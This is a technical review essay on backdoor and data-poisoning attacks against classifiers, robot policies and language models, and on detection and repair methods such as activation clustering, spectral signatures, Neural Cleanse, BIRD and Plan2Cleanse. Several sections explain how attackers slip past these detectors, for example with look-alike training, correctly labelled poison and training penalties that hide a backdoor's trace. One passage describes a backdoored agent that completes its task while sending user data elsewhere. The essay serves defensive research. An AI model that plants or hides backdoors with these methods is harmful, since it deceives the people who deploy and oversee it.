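d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

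Here S is the covariance matrix of the readings. Suppose two sensors have normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.9. If their readings are 2 and 1.8 standard deviations above average, d² is 4, and about one ordinary record in seven is at least that unusual. If one reading is 2 standard deviations above average and the other is average, d² is 21, and only about one ordinary record in 36,000 is at least that unusual.

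In real data, a walking robot cycles through several quite different poses, so its readings don't form a single cluster. A test that assumes they do will miss some poisoned steps and flag some ordinary ones. Poisoned actions are even harder to detect because *CS-GBA* shifts them only slightly. The paper's text describes the false reward as the maximum, which might stand out, but its algorithm uses a more ordinary value.

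*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents another attack on offline data, calls for defences that go beyond simple outlier detection. It suggests, among other things, modelling the environment's dynamics along with the model's uncertainty. A defender could then predict the next state from each recorded state and action, and flag records where a confident prediction is wrong. This would be a more general form of the check on consecutive records, but it would not catch Kalra's red square if the model ignored that corner of the image.

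### Looking for a separate group inside the network

The best-known filters come from work on classifiers in 2018. They look at the network's latent representation of each example, meaning the numbers in a hidden layer from which the network computes its output. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network gives clean and triggered examples the same label for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the hidden layer. The filter works as follows:

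1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every example.
3. Take the examples that share a label and compress their activations to a few dimensions.
4. Split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison, and if so delete it and retrain.

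The last step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. A small cluster is suspicious, and so is a clean split, which defenders measure with the silhouette score. For each point, this score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the point's average distance to others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to points in the other cluster. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes another test, in which defenders train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to label the removed examples. If the new labels differ from the recorded ones, the cluster is probably poison. Correctly labelled poison would tend to pass this test, because a model that never learned the trigger should agree with the recorded labels.

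Spectral signatures, the other standard filter, skips the clustering. It takes the representations h(x) of all examples with one label, finds their mean μ and the direction v in which they vary most, and scores each example:

score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison lies far enough from the clean data to determine v. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the two groups' means are a distance d apart. Along the line between them, the variance is then

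σ² + ε(1 − ε)d²

where σ² is the variance within each group. With 5% poison and a gap of five standard deviations, the variance more than doubles. With 0.3% poison and the same gap it rises by 7%, and some harmless variation in the data could easily be larger.

Gradient-based filters use each training example's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would make the network fit that example better. If poisoned examples all train the network to follow the same unusual rule, their gradients should point the same way. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists gradient clustering among the early filters for classifiers.

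Poisoned robot data may also carry a detectable signal. Huang and colleagues backdoored vision-language-action models to carry out an entire wrong task, and found that clean and poisoned demonstrations pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. They used this finding to improve their attack, not to build a filter. Even if the two groups conflict on average, a single poisoned demonstration might not stand out.

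### How the filters did on policies

The two standard filters, the spectral test and activation clustering, compare examples that share a label. A policy with continuous actions has no labels, so researchers have had to group the data in other ways. *Stop-and-Go* (2020), an attack on a reinforcement-learning traffic controller, split the data into acceleration and deceleration for the spectral test. For activation clustering, the silhouette score was 0.75 for poisoned data and 0.74 for genuine data. The genuine data already formed two distinct groups, so finding two groups did not indicate poisoning. I expect this to be common in policies, because they behave differently in different phases of a task.

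Gong and colleagues ran the larger test, with nine offline learning algorithms on four tasks. On the three robot-control tasks, the average precision of the two filters (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) was between 5% and 19%, and recall (the share of poisoned records they flagged) was between 7% and 36%. The attack had poisoned 10% of the data. If the filters saw that same mix, flagging records at random would have had 10% precision, so the filters were no better than guessing on two of the three tasks.

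The spectral filter also relied on information that a real defender would not have. It must be told how many records to delete, and the researchers set this to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned ones.

Results varied widely around these averages. On the driving task, where the trigger was a white patch in the image, activation clustering found all the poisoned data with no false alarms when the throwaway policy was trained with conservative Q-learning, but found none of it with three of the other algorithms. A defender can train throwaway policies with several algorithms and compare what the filter flags, but it is hard to know which result to believe.

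False alarms waste more human work when the training data are robot demonstrations than when they are images. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on small photographs in which spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison from a simple patch attack, along with 4.2% of the clean images. With 150 poisoned images in about 50,000, that means discarding some 2,100 good images to remove 147 bad ones. Few people would miss those images, but the same rate applied to 10,000 hours of teleoperated recordings would discard 420 hours of work by human operators.

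A filter that misses some poisoned data can still be worth running, depending on the attack. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, two earlier attacks that try to make a robot complete the attacker's task averaged between 8% and 18% success when 1% of demonstrations were poisoned, and succeeded more often when more were. Removing some of the poisoned data might be enough to defeat attacks like these. It would do much less against an attack that only stops the robot. In the SmolVLA experiment by Bühler and Schutera, one poisoned episode did nearly as much damage as three, so removing two of the three would have achieved little.

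### How correctly labelled examples hide the poison

Filters that examine a network's internal activations can catch poisoned data even when its labels are correct. Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a stronger filter related to spectral signatures, on six existing attacks. It removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from each and only 0.2% of the clean images. One of the six attacks used only correct labels, and SPECTRE removed all of its poisoned images.

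An attacker can get a different result by mixing the two kinds of example. Qi and colleagues put the trigger on two sets of images, gave one set the attacker's label and left the other with its true labels. A network cannot fit both sets using the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. This moves the poisoned images closer to the clean ones in the hidden layer.

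SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the mislabelled images in one of the two attacks built this way and none in the other. Three other filters removed at most 13.3%. After filtering and retraining, one attack still succeeded 62% to 78% of the time and the other 93% to 98%.

The attacker pays for this. The table shows the first attack with 150 mislabelled images and a varying number of correctly labelled ones.

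| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success before filtering | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Besides the correctly labelled images, the attack relied on varying the trigger's appearance between training images and showing a stronger version at test time. Without those last two measures, it succeeded only 52% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 28% of the poison. The poison also became easier to detect when the attacker used many more poisoned images, around 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger.

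The choice of which examples to poison also affects how easily they can be found. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing et al., 2023) found that randomly chosen images tend to be typical of their own class and so are far from the target class once poisoned. Images that a classifier already scores as ambiguous between the two classes blend in better.

Look-alikes for a policy might not hide the poison as well as Qi's correctly labelled images do. Those images carry versions of the same trigger as the mislabelled ones, whereas a look-alike in the driving study by Chen and colleagues is a different event, such as one car passing instead of two. A network might separate the two events widely and still represent the two-car event as a distinct group. Chen and colleagues did not run activation clustering or spectral signatures on their data, arguing that existing backdoor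 defences mainly address static triggers.

### Could the contradictions give the poison away?

An attacker who adds look-alikes fills the dataset with pairs of similar observations and very different actions. In principle a defender could search for exactly that. For each record i, the program would find the k records with the most similar observations, N(i), and compute how much their actions disagree:

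c(i) = (1/k) Σ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖, summed over j in N(i)

Suppose a swerve counts as 1 and driving straight as 0. If half of a triggered record's neighbours are other triggered records and half are look-alikes, its score is 0.5. A record from an ordinary stretch of road might score 0.05. The look-alikes would also score highly, so the program would flag the whole cluster, and someone could then watch the recordings.

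None of the studies of look-alike training discussed here has tried to find the poisoned data before training. The nearest thing to evidence is Chen and colleagues' suggestion that look-alikes too close to the trigger confuse the policy. If the contradiction between those look-alikes and the triggered examples harms training, a search of the data might well find it.

Much would depend on how the program measures similarity. Two drives past the same pair of cars also differ in speed, road shape and position, and those differences could outweigh the one that matters. Unpoisoned human demonstrations also contradict each other, since different people do the same task differently. An attacker could respond by making the look-alikes less similar to the trigger, but then more inputs that fall between the two could falsely activate the backdoor. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's robot policies, the trigger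 and look-alike differ only in a tag at the end of the instruction, so I suspect that sorting the instructions alphabetically would be enough to raise questions.

### A backdoor or a feature of the data?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that any filter is limited because, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

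They support this with examples, not a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection. The pictures were plausible and the labels were still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". In another, they left the dataset unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photo makes an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" because of how that class looks in the original data. A filter that sees only the dataset has no basis for treating the hat as an attack and the tennis ball as a natural feature of the data.

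Robot data offers the same ambiguity. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the initial position of the robot's arm. Every recording has one, and it ought to influence what the arm does next. (The paper leaves defences to future work.)

Every filter relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows that assumption can try to violate it. Activation clustering relies on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in the network's activations, and Qi's attacks make those groups less distinct. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not improving the network's performance on clean ones. An attack that uses correctly labelled examples can violate the second of these assumptions. So a defender who reports that a filter found nothing should also say what kinds of attack it could have detected.

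Khaddaj and colleagues' own reply is to choose an assumption that the attacker cannot break without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, such as its margin in favour of the recorded label, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is how much one more example adds:

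s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The model should respond to the trigger when trained on all the poisoned examples but not when trained on none, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would want to know about it anyway.

To estimate a feature's strength without knowing what the feature is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data and worked out how much each training example affects the output on every other one. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly reinforce each other and deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the dataset. In eight tests on small photographs, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation clustering barely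 helped in most of the same tests.

The assumption failed once, when 5% of the images were poisoned. Even half the dataset then contained so much poison that further poisoned examples changed nothing, and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved the problem by training on random 30% subsets, and they also deleted 20% of the data instead of 10%. But they knew how much of the data was poisoned. A defender who didn't would have to try several settings, and training 100,000 vision-language-action models is impractical.

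I think the argument is right but less discouraging than it sounds, because it only concerns what a filter can learn from the data alone, and defenders usually know more. They may know who recorded an episode, what the reward formula is, or how a knee moves. They also know what should influence the robot's actions. A stop sign is rare and small but drastically changes a car's actions, so a filter that deletes the strongest feature might well delete the records that contain stop signs. A person who looked at the flagged records would restore those and investigate why a sticker on the floor has the same effect.

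Defenders also control the training. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues propose using that control to expose the poisoned samples. They criticise most earlier filters for letting the attack proceed and only then inspecting the model for traces of it.

### Training on poison that nobody has found

If filtering fails, the defender can try to limit the poison's effect. Chen and colleagues tested two such defences on their driving policy, which they had trained to brake or turn left suddenly when two cars passed at once. Smoothing replaces each recorded action in the training data with an average over three consecutive steps. DP-SGD, a training method from privacy research, caps the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them, so that unusual examples have less influence. The table gives the share of episodes in which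 the car did not reach its destination, with maps again identified by the reward of a clean policy.

| Map | Trigger, no defence | Smoothing, target is braking | Smoothing, target is turning | DP-SGD, either target | Clean policy, ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 (easy) | 100% | 21% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 267 | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| 319 | 100% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

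For braking, smoothing brought failures on the two harder maps close to those of a clean policy in ordinary traffic, but it barely helped with turning. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing may not handle turns well because a turn involves both speed and steering.

The way averaging combines actions may also explain the result. In this simulator, throttle and brake are the positive and negative ends of one control. If the car is accelerating at 0.5 and the attacker inserts one step of full braking at −1, the average over the three steps is (0.5 − 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0, and the car coasts. Steering is normally near zero, so the neighboring steps don't cancel a turn. One step of full left becomes three steps at a third of the strength, and the car ends up pointing in roughly the same wrong direction. A car can also recover from slowing down, but it has failed once it leaves the road. This explanation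 holds only if the recorded braking was brief, since a long stretch would survive the averaging, and the paper doesn't give the duration.

Smoothing also weakens every genuine emergency stop in the dataset. The published comparison covers only episodes with the trigger, so it is unknown how much smoothing harms normal driving.

DP-SGD failed in every condition. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples not producing abnormally large gradients, so the cap on gradient size has little effect. That is compatible with the conflict that Huang and colleagues observed, because gradients of normal size can still point in an unusual direction. The amount of poison probably matters too. The cap limits each gradient but not their sum, and with 10% of trajectories poisoned, many modest gradients push in the same direction while the random noise tends to average out. The team also applied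 DP-SGD only to the network that chooses actions, so the rest of the algorithm could presumably still learn from the false rewards.

The same privacy technique can give a guarantee if the noise is strong enough. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an attacker changes at most r records or trajectories, the poisoned policy's expected return satisfies

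J(π⁺) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(π) − bδ)

Here π is the policy that the same noisy training would produce from clean data, b is the highest possible return, and ε and δ describe how much r changes to the data can affect the outcome of training. More noise makes ε smaller. If δ is negligible, guaranteeing half the clean return requires an ε of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Liu and colleagues report certifying that level with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work.

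The guarantee holds whether or not anyone can identify the poison, which avoids Khaddaj's problem. It is still weak for a car, since a policy could earn half the normal return and crash often. The bound is also relative to the noisy policy's return, and heavy noise can make that policy worse to begin with. Finally, a return certified in trigger-free conditions does not show how the policy will drive when the trigger appears. To learn that, the owner would have to evaluate the bound in an environment that contains the trigger.

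## Can a trained policy be searched for a hidden trigger?

A defender who receives a finished policy can search for inputs that set off its backdoor. This often works because most backdoors also respond to rough copies of the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to find the exact one. Responding to rough copies also causes false activations. An attacker can make the search much harder by training the policy to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and in tests on image classifiers this method defeated several well-known detectors. Nobody seems to have repeated those tests on a policy.

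### An approximate trigger is enough

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, began with image classifiers. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target. For a label t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier f answer t on clean images x, by minimising

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here p is the patch's pattern, and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image. The first term is small when the patch works, the second is small when it covers little of the image, and λ sets the balance between them.

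Some patch works for every label, even in a clean model. Covering an image with a picture of a frog will make a classifier answer "frog". But if an attacker has trained in a shortcut to one label, that label should need a much smaller patch than the others. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index:

A = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median, and an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the patches for ten labels have a median size of 60 pixels and a MAD of 8. If the smallest patch is 20 pixels, its index is 3.4 and the defender flags the model, whereas a smallest patch of 45 pixels has an index of 1.3 and the model passes.

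The patch that comes out may look nothing like the attacker's. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, count a search as successful if it returns any candidate whose attack success rate reaches a set threshold. They also work out a simple baseline, in which the defender draws candidates at random and tests each on enough inputs to judge it. If a share ρ of all candidates works, the chance of failure stays below δ with

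L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)

candidates. For a 5% chance of failure, that is 369 candidates if one in a hundred works and about 37,000 if one in ten thousand does. Here ρ is a share of the search space, not of the inputs that a deployed model receives, so it is different from the false activation rate. Look-alike training can lower both. Methods like Neural Cleanse also do better than random draws because they follow the network's gradients, and a near miss can raise the probability of the target label without changing the answer.

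The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that had teams compete to identify backdoored models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. A team from Purdue reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two object-detection rounds. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

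These searches assume that the trigger is small and always roughly the same. The TrojAI report notes that they work poorly when several triggers lead to one label, or when the trigger resembles normal data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread over the whole input, such as a faint overlay or a slight warping of the image. Some later methods therefore search in the network's hidden layers. Triggers with several parts are also hard to find, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

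### What happened when the backdoor became narrower

Qiu and colleagues developed BELT, their version of look-alike training, mainly to defeat detectors of this kind. They ran Neural Cleanse ten times on each model with a patch trigger, and the average anomaly index was below 2 for every model trained with look-alikes. The reconstructed patches resembled those from a clean model, which consisted of natural features of the target class.

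ABS, another detector, raises the activity of single neurons to see which ones push the output towards a label. It reconstructs a trigger from each of the ten most suspicious neurons and flags the model if a reconstructed trigger works more than 88% of the time. This success rate was close to 100% for the ordinary backdoor, but for the narrowed ones it was about the same as for a clean model.

MNTD trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by their outputs on a set of chosen queries. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Qiu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on 2,048 networks of each kind and tested it on 256 of each. Its AUC was 95.6% on ordinary backdoors and 75.8% on backdoors narrowed through the data alone.

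The narrowed backdoors in that test were also weaker, with an attack success rate of 85.3% instead of 99.7%, but this probably explains little of the fall in AUC. When the attacker also controlled the training, attack success was 95.4% and the AUC was still only 77.6%.

The largest differences appeared with MOTH, which tries to repair a model without first checking for a backdoor. MOTH generates small changes that make the model classify images of one class as another, then retrains the model on the changed images with their correct labels. The table shows how often the true trigger still worked after the repair, for attackers who controlled only the data.

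| Trigger | Small photographs, ordinary backdoor | Small photographs, with look-alikes | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 32.5% | 98.6% | 38.3% | 77.6% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 33.7% | 96.4% | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| Visible pattern generated for each image | 9.8% | 92.5% | 57.8% | 77.3% |
| Nearly invisible noise generated for each image | 1.2% | 87.8% | 66.9% | 74.5% |

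The results for traffic signs are less informative because in seven of those eight cases the repair also cut accuracy on ordinary signs from above 96% to 76% or less, leaving the model too inaccurate to be worth using.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the narrowed backdoors' higher exclusivity, but their numbers fit that explanation poorly. On the small photographs, look-alikes barely raised the exclusivity of the invisible-noise backdoor, yet its success after repair rose from 1.2% to 87.8%. The faint-picture backdoor still had a low score after look-alike training and remained almost intact after the repair. The score depends on the most distant variant that still works, so it may be a poor guide to the variants that a repair method generates. Look-alike training clearly helps the attacker here, but a defender can't tell from the exclusivity score whether a detector will work.

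They also tried pruning, which deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean data. Pruning did not remove the narrowed patch backdoor until 90% of the neurons were gone and the model was useless. They did not report the same test on the ordinary backdoor, so this failure may have nothing to do with look-alikes.

Adding random noise to every input could disrupt a narrow backdoor, which depends on a precise trigger, but in a test by Qiu and colleagues the noise reduced clean accuracy much more than attack success. They think defenders have a better chance of finding the backdoor by examining the training data, because the poisoned examples may still stand out in the network's hidden layers if the attacker cannot control the training. A user who downloads only the finished model can't do this because they don't have the training data.

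All of these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, and published tests of newer ones on backdoors narrowed this way are hard to find. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) comes fairly close. Its detector suppresses each class's natural features during the search to make a backdoor's shortcut easier to see. It performed well against Adaptive-Blend, one of the attacks by Qi, Xie and colleagues in which some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. This result is encouraging, but those images don't directly teach the network to reject near misses, so it doesn't establish how the detector would do against BELT.

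### Triggers made of words

Searching a language model is harder in one way, because tokens (words or pieces of words) can't be changed gradually as pixels can, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 100 trillion three-token sequences. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which adapts to text the method of suppressing natural features, compared its search with several earlier methods. Some of the earlier methods could recover a one-token trigger on certain models and datasets, but they fell furthest behind on a three-token trigger.

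A search can also mistake ordinary words for triggers. The word "awful" pushes any classifier of film reviews towards "negative", with or without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search has to exclude such words, and that several earlier methods were never shown to find the real triggers. A substitute that also activates the backdoor is enough to flag a model as suspect, but blocking the real trigger requires knowing the original phrase.

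Some defenders compare the fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean models instead of searching inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that this method flagged every backdoor tested. In one run with 50 suspect models, the first version of the statistic also flagged two of six clean models. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoor. Zero false alarms among six clean models is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 39%, and for one of the three model families the threshold was based on a single clean model.

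*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) takes another approach, comparing a suspect model with its original version on ordinary text. One test model had a backdoor that made it talk about whales. It almost never did so without the trigger, but the probability of whale-related words was still slightly raised, enough for one method to rank them first. A backdoor can therefore leave a trace on ordinary inputs even when its false activation rate is near zero.

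An attacker who controls the training can also remove this trace. The same paper describes versions of each backdoor trained with a penalty for assigning probability to the revealing words when the trigger is absent. This penalty reduces slight tendencies to produce those words across all the ordinary prompts in the training data, whereas look-alike training corrects misfires on inputs near the trigger. An attacker who can only contribute poisoned data can't change the loss function, so they would have to achieve the same effect with examples.

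### When the trigger is a sequence of events

Neural Cleanse tests one image and reads one label. With a policy, the defender may have to find a series of events of unknown length, and the damage may appear only later. There may also be no obvious target label.

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in two-player games between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants". They used the BackdooRL attack, in which a particular series of movements by the opponent makes the victim lose. In a plot of the victim's reward after activation, the backdoor was hard to recognise from the first step, but the fall in total reward was clear by about 40 steps.

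PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to provoke that fall:

1. The defender freezes the suspect policy and lets a new policy play against it. The new policy's reward is the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
2. The new policy acts for a short period, 10 steps in the humanoid games and 40 in the ant game.
3. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's reward.
4. If the suspect falls over, or its reward is abnormally low, the movements count as a trigger and the new policy receives a bonus.
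5. The defender repeats the training from many random starting conditions, called seeds.

The waiting period gives delayed harm time to appear. It also makes the test fairer, because a healthy humanoid is unlikely to fall when its opponent is doing nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. With enough seeds, the method classified all of them correctly. Because only 50 clean agents were tested each time, the true false-alarm rate in each game could still be as high as about 6%.

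The number of seeds a defender needs depends on the backdoor. In three of the games, one seed was enough to catch about 80% of the backdoored agents, and three were enough to catch all of them. But among the backdoor variants tested, each seed's chance of success was as low as 11.6% for ants. At that rate, if seeds are independent, a defender would need 25 for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. The variants hardest to detect made the victim act randomly or stand still, which loses fewer games than falling over and so leaves a weaker signal.

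Loose triggering again helped the defender. In the sumo game, movements noticeably different from normal play were likely to activate the backdoor. In several games, PolicyCleanse found triggers that resembled the real ones but did not match them.

### Using the policy's own expectations

In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) search for a trigger using the value network, which predicts future reward in many reinforcement-learning systems. The attacks they study reward the agent during training for doing what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. The value network then learns to predict a high return whenever the trigger is present, even though the real return will be very low.

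BIRD looks for a small, compact change to the observation that leads the policy to actions with the highest predicted value. It then adds this change to a clean environment and measures what the agent really earns:

φ = (return with the change − return without it) / largest possible difference

A clean policy's value network has no falsely high value estimates to exploit, so the change should help the agent or make little difference. For a backdoored policy, φ should be close to −1, and the researchers flag a policy when φ is −0.9 or lower. This works better than judging the size of the reconstructed trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, because tiny changes can mislead clean networks too.

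BIRD was tested on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. The results are reported as F1 scores, which combine missed backdoors and false alarms in one number. BIRD scored 1.0 in one cooperative combat game and 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert, which corresponds to finding all five backdoors and flagging one clean policy. In a game where one humanoid has to block another, it scored 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Five clean policies are too few to give a useful false alarm rate in any of the games.

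BIRD's repair step was more convincing. It resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, then retrains the policy with that trigger present and the true reward. Ordinary retraining in a clean environment barely changed the backdoors. Resetting the neurons mattered because the reconstructed trigger can differ from the real one. In Qbert, when the real trigger appeared, the agent scored zero if it had been retrained without the reset and 12,694 if it had been retrained with it.

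The method has two limits. Policies trained by behavioural cloning, including most vision-language-action models, usually have no value network to search. An attacker can also create a backdoor without inflating any rewards. In the malicious-simulator attack by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, the agent learns to obey the trigger because disobeying it leads to a stretch of random actions. That training should not make a triggered state look unusually valuable, so BIRD's search might well go in the wrong direction.

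### Searching by planning

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used by programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the current state of a simulator, and each branch is a possible action by the opponent. The search tries an action, simulates the suspect policy's response and what follows, and gives higher scores to branches that lower the suspect policy's return. It then spends more of its budget exploring those branches and similar actions. The method needs a simulator but not access to the policy's weights or value network.

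The main tests used three simulated environments: a race between ants, a race between humanoids, and a mobile network in which the policy assigns phones to base stations. In the network, a malicious phone sends a pattern of signals that makes the policy disrupt another user's connection. The researchers built ten backdoored policies for each environment. The table gives the share of random seeds for which a search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

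| Task | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, very responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, barely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The first column is a useful check that the original PolicyCleanse experiments lacked. In the ant race, a defender could do as well with random movements as with PolicyCleanse. The researchers attribute this to the ant's limited range of motion. A backdoor that random movements activate so easily would probably not stay hidden for long.

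Plan2Cleanse also found triggers in fewer simulated steps, averaging 46 in the humanoid race against 765 for PolicyCleanse, and 384 against 1,296 in the ant race. The triggers it found were closer to the real one than normal movements were, though still some distance away. In the humanoid race, the average distance was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for normal movements.

The full search found no triggers in clean policies in any environment, but the paper does not report how many clean policies it covered. With random noise added to the rewards in the two races, there were no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. This suggests that noisy rewards rarely cause false alarms, but it is weaker evidence about how the method would treat clumsy clean policies, and every policy handles some situations badly.

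In the Atari games, Plan2Cleanse has an easier task because the trigger is already visible in some of the frames it uses. It covers one part of the screen at a time and records which part changes the policy's action when covered. This can locate a visible trigger but wouldn't discover one that has never appeared.

After finding a trigger, the program can also protect the policy during use. When an opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the program simulates several alternatives and picks the best one. The next table compares its recovered performance with BIRD's. The two methods' Atari scores are not comparable because the experiments used different episode lengths and showed the trigger at different rates.

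| Defence | Task | Without the trigger | With the trigger | With the trigger, after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Breakout, score | 298 | 8 | 269 |
| BIRD | Seaquest, score | 1,719 | 146 | 1,686 |
| BIRD | Humanoid blocking game, wins | 52.8% | 16.5% | 46.7% |
| Plan2Cleanse | Breakout, score | 22.9 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | Pong, score | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Plan2Cleanse | Humanoid race, wins | 47.0% (clean agent) | 34.7% | 53.3% |

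In the humanoid race, the defended policy won more often than a clean one. Part of the gain must therefore come from planning ahead, which would presumably improve any policy, rather than from removing the backdoor's effect. A clean agent with the same planner would have been the right comparison. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, behind PolicyCleanse's 40.3%. Planning also takes a lot of computation in the two races, about 2,000 simulated steps for each replacement action. On the mobile network it took only 26 milliseconds.

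### Would these searches find a narrow backdoor?

The main experiments for the three methods don't include a backdoor trained on look-alikes. BIRD's developers tried a trigger that changes shape and place, but it failed as an attack. They also tried restricting the size of the network's weights. The nearest case is the barely responsive backdoor in the Plan2Cleanse tests, but that one was hard to find because it seldom activated, whereas a narrow backdoor may activate every time it receives the exact trigger.

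In the driving study by Chen, Feng and colleagues, the trigger was two cars passing at once. Without look-alike training, situations that resembled the trigger eliminated almost all of the reward, so a search that found a single passing car would have had a very strong clue. With look-alike training, the reward in those situations stayed close to normal. This suggests that look-alike training would make the trigger harder to find by tree search, which concentrates on areas where the reward has already begun to fall. If the reward doesn't fall until the trigger is almost complete, tree search has little to guide it and becomes much more like random search.

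Look-alike training leaves gaps, though. The driving study trained only on events fairly far from the trigger, and a search might find closer ones that still cause a swerve. In the robot policies trained by Syeda and Elmahallawy, some tags absent from training still activated the backdoor, but a defender would also have had to find the false joint reading. It would be easy to measure how much these gaps help a defender's search by running Plan2Cleanse on two sets of policies with the same trigger, only one of them trained with look-alikes.

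All three searches also depend on the attacker's behaviour lowering the return. A humanoid's return drops when it falls over, but a language-model agent could complete the user's task while sending the user's data elsewhere, with no change in its return. Plan2Cleanse suggests that defenders write their own rules for undesirable outcomes, such as a fall or a dropped connection. A rule against contacting unknown servers would work the same way, but the defender has to think of it beforehand.

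### What theory rules out

Even when a working trigger exists, a backdoor's success rate doesn't determine how long a search will take. Hwang and Seok prove this with two families of backdoored classifiers. The defender knows every model in the family but not which one they have been given. In both families, each trigger works equally well and each test returns the same mix of answers on average. But in one family, the wrong answers let the defender rule out about half of the main group of candidate models at a time, while in the other, a test may rule out only one.

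With 24 possible models, the first family takes at most four tests and the second takes seven. The gap grows without limit as the families get larger. If the defender learns only whether the attacker's label appeared, both families take 23 tests. Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted numbers with trained image classifiers. The construction is artificial, but it suggests that people testing a policy should record its exact actions, because recording only whether each episode failed discards information that could guide the search.

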